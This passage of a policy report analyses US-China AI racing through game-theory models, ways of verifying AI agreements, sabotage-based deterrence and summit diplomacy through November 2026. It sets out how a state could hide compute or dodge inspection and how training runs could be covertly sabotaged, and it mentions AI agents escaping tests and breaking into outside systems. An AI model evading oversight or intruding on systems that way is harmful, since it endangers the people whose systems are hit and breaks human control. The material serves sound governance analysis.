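Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing has less advantage over a safe pace. Patience also helps sustain pacing when the hazard grows with distance, since the worst dangers of a race come late.

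The same firms may race if they begin too far above the threshold. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, the values used in the paper's examples, two equal firms on the threshold can pace forever. If they start more than about 0.06 units of capability above it, they race, because waiting for safety to catch up would freeze their profits while the danger continued. This is a reason to start Amodei's proposal early, since companies may be less willing to slow down once they are well beyond what they can control.

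### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn about a breakthrough only months later. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay, *L*, between building a model and deploying it. A firm that has agreed to pace can race in secret for that long and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). When the rival finds out, it can start racing too, but it can't close the gap.

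The longest delay at which firms can keep pacing depends on the hazard. With the same profits and discount rate, and *g* at 0.5, a constant hazard of 0.9 allows a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09. Below the lower cutoff, the firms would race even if they could see everything without delay. Above the upper cutoff, they can keep pacing however long the delay is.

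The authors suggest that firms could help themselves by revealing internal progress, for instance through evaluators who work inside the company, as Amodei also proposed. Companies that want to pace themselves would accept such evaluators out of self-interest, because each could slow down without fearing that it had already lost.

### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh model firms and suggest only that their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, both firms earn more when they advance equally, because α is greater than β, but governments that care mainly about relative power gain much less from joint progress. If β were 1.9 instead of 1, with the other numbers unchanged, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 and the upper one would stay at 1. Racing and pacing would then both be possible across almost the whole range below 1. Such intense rivals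 would gain little from racing together, but each would still fear being the only one to slow down.

States may also hide more than companies do. A company eventually has to release a product to make money from it, whereas a government could keep a military system secret for years. In a race between states, the delay could therefore be too long for pacing to last unless the hazard was high.

### Whether it helps to know

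The models seem to support opposite conclusions about whether competitors should have more information. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing, and Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would leave more room for a moratorium. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh want firms to reveal more, and the RAND paper says cooperation requires shared knowledge of the risks and what the other side is doing.

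Much of the conflict comes from how players can use the information. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once and then the race ends, so a team that learns its rival is close can use that knowledge only to cut corners. In a race that continues, a firm can also respond to its rival's behaviour, so each has a reason to keep its promise if it knows the other will notice a breach.

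A state can judge from a rival's capability whether it could win by taking more risks, and from the rival's speed whether the rival is keeping an agreement. But an inspector who measured one would usually learn a good deal about the other. To reveal less about the exact gap between the two sides, the inspector could report only whether each had stayed within an agreed limit.

Information about the danger itself raises fewer problems. In all of these models, both governments would show more restraint if they learned that losing control was more likely or more harmful than they had thought. If both believed it, such evidence could restrain them more than skilful diplomacy.

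### What the models leave out

In all these models, competitors can go faster by being less careful, and one competitor's disaster can harm the others. Racing is rational in them when the prize is large enough relative to that harm, but none of the papers finds it rational at every level of danger. The models omit much of what makes the actual contest difficult.

Most of these analyses treat a country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that American politicians also compete with each other, with a presidential election every four years. A president who wants visible growth before the next election may discount a disaster that would probably come later, and such impatience favours racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A government also cannot always control its companies, which may feel pressure from a close race with each other even when their country has a comfortable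 lead.

A third country would complicate a deal between the first two. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium, based on the 2013 results for larger numbers of teams. They also assume that the race ends when someone wins. If the loser carried on and built its own superintelligence, the safety of that system would matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a version of this problem in which the loser's precautions affect the overall risk, so each state gets less benefit from its own caution. Each takes half as many precautions as it would if only the winner's mattered, when enmity is at its highest, neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities, and both contribute equally to safety.

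Mistaken beliefs may be the most serious omission from these models. The RAND paper assumes that both countries see the benefits and risks in the same way, and Roussel and colleagues use one value of *C* for both states. If one of their equal rivals puts *C* at 3 and the other puts it at 1, the second will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will race too, though it would have paused with a partner that shared its fears. If it doesn't know, it may pause alone and end up with −0.19, its worst result.

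The opposite mistake is just as harmful. If both governments put *C* at 3 but each thinks the other puts it at 1, both will race. Each gets −0.03 when it could have had 0.50, and the other's racing seems to confirm its fear, as in any security dilemma.

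## Whether restraint could be checked and enforced

People who reject an agreement to slow or halt AI usually say the other side would cheat. A country that kept its word might discover a breach only after its rival had built AGI. Inspectors would have to find cheating early, and the honest side would need a response it was willing to carry out.

### Germs and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, signed it, and then expanded its own weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research.

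In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact ended its offensive programme in 1969, but without inspections it had no good way to prove this.

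The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, with inspectors from the other side watching. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one. American inspectors lived outside its gates for years and could X-ray what came out, but they had no right to search the factory. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the treaty as an example of how new ways of checking can make a new agreement possible.

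The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the charge and kept the missile. The United States had detected the breach but could not reverse it, and it withdrew in 2019, ending the treaty.

As in biology, the same equipment can be used for permitted and forbidden AI work. But the largest AI projects need enormous sites full of specialised machines, which makes them more like missile factories. How well inspection would work depends largely on how long they continue to need such sites.

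### Counting the chips

Hardware is the easiest part of AI to check because chips are physical goods. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) predicts that frontier developers will depend even more on computing power as their systems become more capable.

Satellites and spies can already find large data centres and the power stations built to supply them. Inspectors could count the chips inside by comparing each site's declaration with chip companies' sales records, much as officials do when they enforce export controls. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on this method in Plan A, its draft agreement between the United States and China. The group estimates that it could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

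That figure deserves caution. If Anthropic is right that China has obtained many smuggled chips, the buyers had good reason to keep their purchases out of the sales records. The group's *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Counting the chips in a data centre doesn't tell an inspector whether the operator is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments can't yet verify compliance with rules about such computations, but could after a few years of intense work. They reach this conclusion despite assuming that algorithms improve quickly, that developers can train large models across many small sites, and that an agreement must also cover secret military uses of AI.

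Their proposal is meant to let a country prove what a computer did without revealing the data it used. Suppose China wants to show that a data centre is running an approved model. Hardware at the site turns the code and data into a short string of characters called a cryptographic commitment. The string reveals nothing about the data, but any change to the data would produce a different string. If American inspectors later ask about a particular computation, China loads the original data into a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. A program there checks that the data match the string, tests whether the computation broke the rules, and reports only the result.

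Some leading chips already have security features that could produce these strings. But each country would have to trust the other's hardware, because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. New chips with better features would take several years to design, make and install.

Harack and colleagues propose instead to put the checking equipment in the network cables, where it would record what passes between the machines. Such devices don't need the most advanced chips, so the two countries could make them together in older factories. A focused effort might produce them in months, but Harack and colleagues say the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale are still unknown.

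Newer work develops this second approach. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which network taps collect the evidence and separate machines, cut off from the outside world, examine it. These machines can repeat a sample of the work and check whether the output matches. Neither country has to trust chips made by the other. The overview expresses doubt that checking only totals, such as the computing power used to train a model, would be enough.

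Inspectors could also slow forbidden training by limiting how fast each rack of chips can send data. Machines training a large model constantly exchange updates to it, while a finished model mostly sends and receives text. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need more than a day to send a full update to a model with a trillion parameters (at one byte per parameter). But developers can compress the updates and send them less often, and one group has already trained a 72-billion-parameter model that way. Nobody knows how well this would work for a much larger model.

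Regularly wiping the machines' memory would make such tricks harder. But in an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, proving that a single rack had been wiped took about 24 hours, and the process apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Because so many parts of the system are untested, it needs exercises in which experts try to cheat it, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommended.

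Inspectors also have to be able to apply the rule. Ideally they would check whether a model is safe, but researchers don't yet understand safety well enough to write such a rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore uses a limit on the computing power used in training as a substitute. Computing power is easier to measure, but a fixed limit permits increasingly capable models as algorithms improve.

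### What could stay hidden

A better algorithm may fit in a few pages or in one researcher's memory. Small experiments can run on a few chips, including home gaming processors, the most powerful of which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Harack and colleagues point out that exempting weaker hardware would make an agreement much easier to carry out but would leave a good deal of AI work unregulated.

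*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 ways to check compliance and warns that a scheme is only as strong as its weakest part. Perfect audits of declared data centres would achieve little if a country had large undeclared ones. Testing the AI products that companies sell wouldn't reveal what a government runs in private.

| What to check | Main methods | State of the methods |
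|---|---|---|
| **Large data centres** | Satellite images, power supply, spying | Available now |
| **Number of chips** | Sales records, visits | Available, if governments allow access |
| **What declared chips compute** | Cryptographic commitments, network taps | A few years of intense work |
| **What staff know** | Interviews, whistleblowers | Quick to set up, unreliable alone |
| **AI inside weapons** | Inspection of the devices | Very limited now, still limited in five years |
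| **Small runs and new algorithms** | Mostly spying and informants | No dependable method |

People may notice a secret project that instruments miss. It would need skilled researchers, whose disappearance from ordinary work might attract attention, and any of them could talk. Pasechnik revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but about 15 years after it began to expand. An agreement could promise to protect whistleblowers, though a Chinese engineer might not rely on that promise, and an American with a security clearance would also take a serious risk by speaking out.

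Inspection has drawbacks even when nobody cheats. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt to superintelligence, admit that their treaty would give up America's technological lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the checks might leak sensitive information. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the openness that proves a country is keeping its promise can also show an enemy where it is weak. The neutral data centre is meant to provide that proof without exposing either country's secrets. It would have to withstand the best hackers of both countries, and Harack and colleagues still list its design among the subjects for research.

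### How long a cheater would need

Finding a breach helps only if there is still time to act. In 1989, when the United States assessed how well it could verify a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, it asked whether it could collect the evidence, how much cheating would matter, and whether it could respond in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, applies the same reasoning to a pause in AI development.

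He imagines a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their AI, and then the follower secretly carries on. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's existing work. Learning closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it is fast at first and slows as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research goes at a constant speed, it catches up after

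ln(1 + *u*)/δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month, and *u* is how many times faster the follower gains from learning than from its own research when the leader stops. With δ at 13.3% and *u* at 3.9, it needs about 12 months, twice its original lag. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, learning provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. He didn't measure that share. He took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project and worked out what would make them consistent.

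The response window is the time a cheating rival needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If catching up takes twelve months and restarting takes two, the leader has ten months to discover the cheating. If the leader discovers it later than that, the rival will be ahead by the time the leader has restarted.

The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries obey. Both keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. The follower's AI is no closer to the leader's than before, but the follower can now do the research faster if it decides to cheat. The table is based on the assumption that the leader can restart at once.

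| Months into the pause | Response window | Detections needed per 100 months of cheating | Worth the cost to both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 months | 3.2 | Yes |
| **6** | 10.3 months | 3.7 | Yes |
| **12** | 8.6 months | 4.5 | Yes |
| **18** | 7.1 months | 5.4 | Yes |
| **24** | 5.7 months | 6.7 | No |

The last two columns come from a game in which a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and cheating successfully is worth 3.2. A cheater caught in time ends up in the race, so it gets 1 instead of 3.2. If the chance of detection is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. This falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement, when *q* is about 32%.

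A one-in-three chance of being caught is therefore enough to make cheating unattractive. But it would do little to reassure the other side, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared miscalculation in Beijing or Washington would want much closer monitoring than the model requires.

Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than avoiding a race is worth, which is 1.5 in this example. The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to reach a 32% chance of detection within it. At Gan's assumed price, the cost reaches 1.5 when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for them.

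The date is very sensitive to his assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost means no agreement is worth starting. The date moves to month 10.9 if restarting takes two months, or if restarting is immediate but computing power doubles every three months instead of every six.

Safety research can make the agreement last longer. If the follower promises to do as much of it as the leader, and inspectors check this too, the follower's AI becomes less likely to cause a disaster while the agreement lasts, so cooperation is worth more. Gan estimates that this cuts the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. If the same cut applies to the risk in his game, the pause becomes worth 2.6 instead of 2.5. A cheater could still catch up just as quickly, but it has more to lose, and both countries will pay more for monitoring. A window of 5.4 months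 is therefore enough, and the agreement holds until month 25.5.

### When the rivals are closer

The follower in Gan's model has much less computing power than the leader and depends heavily on learning from it. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months through its own research alone. That is too short for an agreement at the price Gan assumes for monitoring, but an agreement would be possible if monitoring cost half as much.

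In the model, if the follower has a quarter of the leader's computing power and learns nothing from the leader, an agreement can start only if the follower is at least 4.9 months behind. China has about a fifth of America's AI computing power, and its measured lag of four to eight months is close to that minimum. The model therefore doesn't clearly show whether a deal could start now, but it suggests that one will become harder as China catches up.

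Gan says his payoffs are illustrative and his dates don't predict how long a treaty would last. He also assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. In his main example, a follower that cheated for the whole 36-month pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI better than human experts at everything, at month 39.6. The breach would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead before then.

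A more basic difficulty is that the threat to punish cheating may not be believable. An honest country that catches a cheater is supposed to restart its own programme, which means rejoining a race it thinks might be catastrophic. In the game, racing gives it 1 and waiting gives it 0.6, so it restarts. But in Gan's separate model of AI development, the risk of catastrophe in a race is 80%, twice the figure he uses in the game. At that risk, a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather keep waiting. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring will deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

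A government that is very afraid of AI may be unable to make a convincing threat to race. It needs some other way to punish a cheater.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way to enforce restraint, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival that tries to dominate the world with AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the great powers.

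A threat to sabotage a rival's project is more believable than a threat to race. The project could end in the rival's victory or in a loss of control, and other states would want to prevent both. Sabotaging it would reduce the danger instead of adding a second reckless project. They wouldn't need a treaty or permission to inspect anything, since powerful states already spy on each other's companies and know how to attack computer systems.

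They could also begin with covert sabotage rather than a missile strike. An agent inside the company might tamper with training data, or hackers might quietly spoil a training run so that the model turned out worse than expected. If that failed, an open cyberattack could disable a data centre's cooling or power supply. Bombing would come later, and wider hostilities last. The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges without starting a war. This suggests that sabotage need not lead to war, although Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium.

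Critics ask what would trigger an attack. Other countries can tell when one has tested a nuclear bomb, but AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI that carries out AI research by itself, with each generation quickly building a better one. They want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to different steps, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. That would help, but MiniMax already claims that AI writes 80% of its new code, and a foreign spy would struggle to tell when AI had gone from helping researchers to replacing them. A reporting channel like the one Washington and Beijing have discussed might at least keep them from mistaking an accident for an attack.

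A state might also hide its project. The paper argues that this would be difficult because large data centres are conspicuous and intelligence agencies can penetrate AI companies. It suggests making data centres more transparent, with AI systems helping to inspect them so that human inspectors don't see commercial secrets. Deterrence would then need some of the same technology as a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that better algorithms will make large data centres unnecessary, which is harder to answer.

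The most worrying objection is that such threats would make both sides hurry. A state that expected sabotage might rush to finish before its rival was ready, or move its machines underground. The rival, seeing the construction, might attack while it still could. A commentary critical of nuclear comparisons, published by the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, argues that each side would be tempted to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI for fear that the other would do so first. Neither side gained by striking first during the Cold War because the other could still retaliate, but a state that believes whoever builds AGI first will win everything has no such reason to wait.

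Hendrycks and his co-authors try to reduce this pressure by preferring limited, covert attacks and by asking governments to build data centres far from cities, so that even a bombing would kill few people. These measures make sabotage less likely to lead to a larger war, but they don't remove the advantage of finishing early. The Lowy commentary assumes that governments would rather risk extinction than lose. It also assumes that the winner could dominate a nuclear power, which Fearon disputes. If he is right, governments have less reason to rush, but also less reason to risk war by bombing a rival's data centre.

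### Threats inside an agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes Plan A, which combines an agreement between the United States and China with threats that both accept beforehand. It presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two countries act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the timetable Gan summarises, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029, let AI advance until it matches top human experts in 2035, and then pause for five years. They declare their computing power, open their data centres to auditors, allow large training runs only in audited places, and make AI research public. Each country regulates its own companies and can check what the others are doing, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Other countries with major AI programmes or important chip companies eventually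 join.

If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy the computing power the other had built since signing it, possibly with a kill switch in the other's data centres. Alternatively, each country could build its new data centres within easy reach of its rival, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. The rival could then destroy them without attacking the country that owned them, and ideally without killing anyone.

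This deals with two of the problems with simpler threats. The targets and the reasons for hitting them would be written down, so a fatal misunderstanding would be less likely. Because both countries would lose their newest machines, neither could use the years of peace to build up for a sudden race. In Gan's model, the extra machines from such a buildup shorten the response window.

It also creates new dangers. A false alarm or a hacker might set off a kill switch, and a government might use one during an unrelated crisis, such as a conflict over Taiwan. Canada and Mongolia would host targets in a dispute between two nuclear powers, and could reasonably ask what they would get in return.

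Plan A's supporters expect the checks to be cheap. They think about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and checking would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If they are right, money is unlikely to be the obstacle, and the early expiry dates in Gan's model may be too pessimistic.

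Plan A also says that a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up. Suppose inspectors missed 1.5% of the world's computing power and all of it was in China, which now has 15%. Gan assumes that research speed depends on the square root of computing power, so with a tenth of China's present share, the secret project would do its own research at about a third of the normal speed. By his simpler formula, it would need about 20 months to catch a paused leader instead of 12, which is still less than five years. A pause as long as Plan A's would therefore depend on inspectors finding the project, or on keeping its supply of new chips very small.

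### Whether the deal would hold

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring can show whether a country has broken its promise but can't give the country a reason to keep it. The parties would also have to trust the inspectors, their equipment, the original declarations and whoever settled disputes. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet.

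Inspection helps governments that would prefer a joint halt but fear being deceived, as in a trust game. It doesn't create a common interest where none exists. If one government simply wants to win, better evidence of its cheating will only lead the other to start racing. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh found that companies' ability to pace themselves depends on both the danger and how soon rivals can see hidden progress.

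Enforcement remains less developed than inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons from earlier security agreements but leaves the question of how to respond to confirmed cheating for future work. Under the INF Treaty, the only response was to withdraw. Plan A would use kill switches, but the United States and China would have to install them while they still trusted each other enough to agree on them.

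The agreement would also have to outlast the terms of the leaders who signed it. Plan A would run through the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and a new president might consider it a terrible deal. That president could withdraw, as President Trump did from the INF Treaty, but the United States would then lose every data centre it had built since 2029.

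## What the United States and China have agreed so far

Since their first high-level talks about AI, in November 2023, the United States and China have agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that the two countries should have a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and that they should keep discussing the risks. The American government says they have also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. They have not agreed on any limit that inspectors could check, and none of these agreements prohibits a company in either country from building AGI.

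### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals. The presidents authorised their officials to start talks but did not define what would count as an emergency.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who were there told a newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials suspect "a trap" whenever the United States proposes restricting a capability.

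Chinese officials had some grounds for suspicion. The United States had tightened its chip controls a month before Woodside. Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the American delegation in Geneva, later defended chip controls before the Senate on behalf of Anthropic. A Chinese official could easily take a warning about losing control of AI as another argument for keeping China behind, even if the Americans meant it sincerely.

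The only participant the newspaper names is also an American, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department. A Chinese participant might have complained that the Americans wouldn't discuss the one AI policy that was already hurting China.

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official accounts of the meeting. The agreement lets either country use AI to watch for incoming missiles or recommend targets, as long as a person makes the final decision. It doesn't provide for inspections. The United States didn't have to change its policy, which already required human control, and American officials had been asking China to make the same commitment. Sullivan valued the agreement mainly as proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

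### How Mythos restarted the talks

Biden left office two months later. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but it took a more hands-off view of AI and didn't seem particularly interested. Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year trade truce in autumn 2025 but announced no agreement on AI safety.

Even in May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He told the Los Angeles Times that they regard AI as a winner-takes-all race. Policymakers who see it that way have little reason to enter a negotiation that might slow the leader down.

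But by then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed both governments. The model was so good at breaking into computers that Anthropic restricted access to it. Many people in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and health systems. American officials said the shared alarm had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel.

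In Geneva the Americans had asked China to worry about AI that didn't yet exist. Mythos already existed, and it could presumably break into Chinese computers as easily as American ones. Remler said many Chinese technologists admired it "to the point of despair", and some heads of Chinese laboratories thought they might never catch up with the Americans. China therefore had two reasons to talk. It might have feared an AI that nobody could control, or one under American control.

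American officials were worried about China as well as the technology. In April, the White House had accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, though it didn't accuse the Chinese government of approving this. Mythos seems to have brought the two governments together partly because it made them more afraid of each other.

Remler doubted that China was as uninterested in AGI as its officials claimed, and urged the administration to enter any talks with realistic expectations. The newspaper describes a familiar pattern in which China says it is behind and wins easier terms. Many in Washington now think this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization, and again in the Obama administration's negotiations over cyberattacks. This pattern is a good reason to be careful about a treaty limiting AI development, where a concession to the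 country in second place could do serious harm. It is a weaker objection to exchanging warnings, which would do little to help that country catch up.

### The Beijing and Washington summits

Shortly before Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, a senior American official said that the two countries should set up a channel for AI, but that nobody had yet decided how formal it would be. The visit didn't settle much. Specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* discussed the "uncertain promise" of newly announced channels for dialogue. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and credited the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".

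Xi returned the visit in September. On the day Xi arrived at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". These positions are compatible only if leaving AI alone is enough to keep it under human control.

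By the end of the visit, the United States and China had made their first specific commitments on AI incidents. Yeni Şafak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus* gives the White House's account. The Chinese account comes from Mint and from the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, which appeared in a supplement supplied by Chinese state media.

| | American account | Chinese account |
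|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| **Next session** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incidents** | A channel between the two governments | A channel between the two governments |
| **Terminology** | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American wording |

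The two governments' accounts match on everything except the name. This match is better evidence of a real agreement than either government's word alone. The disagreement over the name is minor, but the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could mislead people, because a meeting might be entirely about chatbots or drones.

Both governments also called their wider relationship one of "strategic stability". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said in May that this relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity", and by September the two governments had added "respect". Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Trump wants to win the race, so he plainly has a different idea of fairness.

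The two countries also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts thought the summit's working groups might keep disputes from escalating, though the summit produced no major breakthrough. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US security official, told a panel that these limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

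In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said he expected the countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, which goes beyond what either government announced in September. He still described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

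### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese hospital. The company has to notice and tell the American government, which must decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to China. Chinese officials must then receive the message, believe it and pass it to whoever can fix the hospital's computers.

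The early steps are currently the slowest. The Medicare break-in showed that a company may wait months before telling anyone, and governments can't use a hotline to warn each other about an incident neither knows about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents.

The governments would also have to agree on a threshold. Triolo's likely trigger, an agent's unauthorised access to a computer, would set a low one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, because it seems to have done little harm.

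A low threshold would produce many more messages, and officials who received reports every week might stop reading them carefully. But a high threshold would leave out the small failures that both governments could learn from with the least harm. The governments could use both thresholds, sending a regular summary of minor incidents and calling immediately about dangerous ones. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

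A common scale would help officials decide how to respond to an incident. Nuclear regulators have used one since 1990, with levels from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (a major accident). One weakness of the nuclear scale is that governments grade their own accidents. Japan first rated the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 at 4, then raised it to 5, and did not raise it to 7 until a month after the tsunami.

Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks with AI, but the victim may be unable to tell which has happened. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the Chinese government would have seen hundreds of coordinated agents running on American models. For a week after the attack ended, the American government could not have explained it, because OpenAI had no explanation.

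Even a prompt explanation might not convince anyone, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also say it was an accident. To be believed, an innocent government might have to share logs or details of the model, which a company would want to keep secret. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. He suggests assigning technical staff to it, in existing AI safety institutes or in new agencies.

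A telephone link between governments also requires someone willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two defence ministries already had a telephone link, but Chinese leaders were angry and didn't want to use it. Technical staff who exchanged routine reports every week might be easier to reach during a crisis than ministers.

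The channel could change what each country believes about the danger, though it wouldn't slow either country's AI development. In the game-theory models, two governments may race because each wrongly thinks the other isn't afraid of losing control. Regular reports of accidents would give both governments the same evidence and let each see how seriously the other took it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit" because it requires no agreement on what to do next.

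### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to computing power, and China had threatened countermeasures. A dispute over chips had derailed the AI talks in Geneva, but this time the presidents still discussed AI, perhaps because both wanted to protect their trade truce and because AI accidents had become harder to dismiss as theoretical.

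The most striking result comes from one side only. On 20 November, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from the same interview:

- People should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
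- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a person being involved.

The three versions would have very different effects. Under the first, a drone could not choose a target by itself. Under the second, it might be able to if the strike was small. The third could permit a whole campaign of automated attacks once a general had ordered it to start. Bessent didn't explain which version the presidents had agreed to, and remarks in a television interview are usually less precise than treaty language.

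China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That principle could cover weapons, but the account doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents the principle as Xi's view, not as a joint commitment. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which might include AI.

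No written statement issued after the talks mentioned the military agreement Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Lima promise on nuclear weapons was narrower, but each government had put it on record. If a Chinese commander let AI run an attack, the United States could cite only Bessent's recollection of the agreement.

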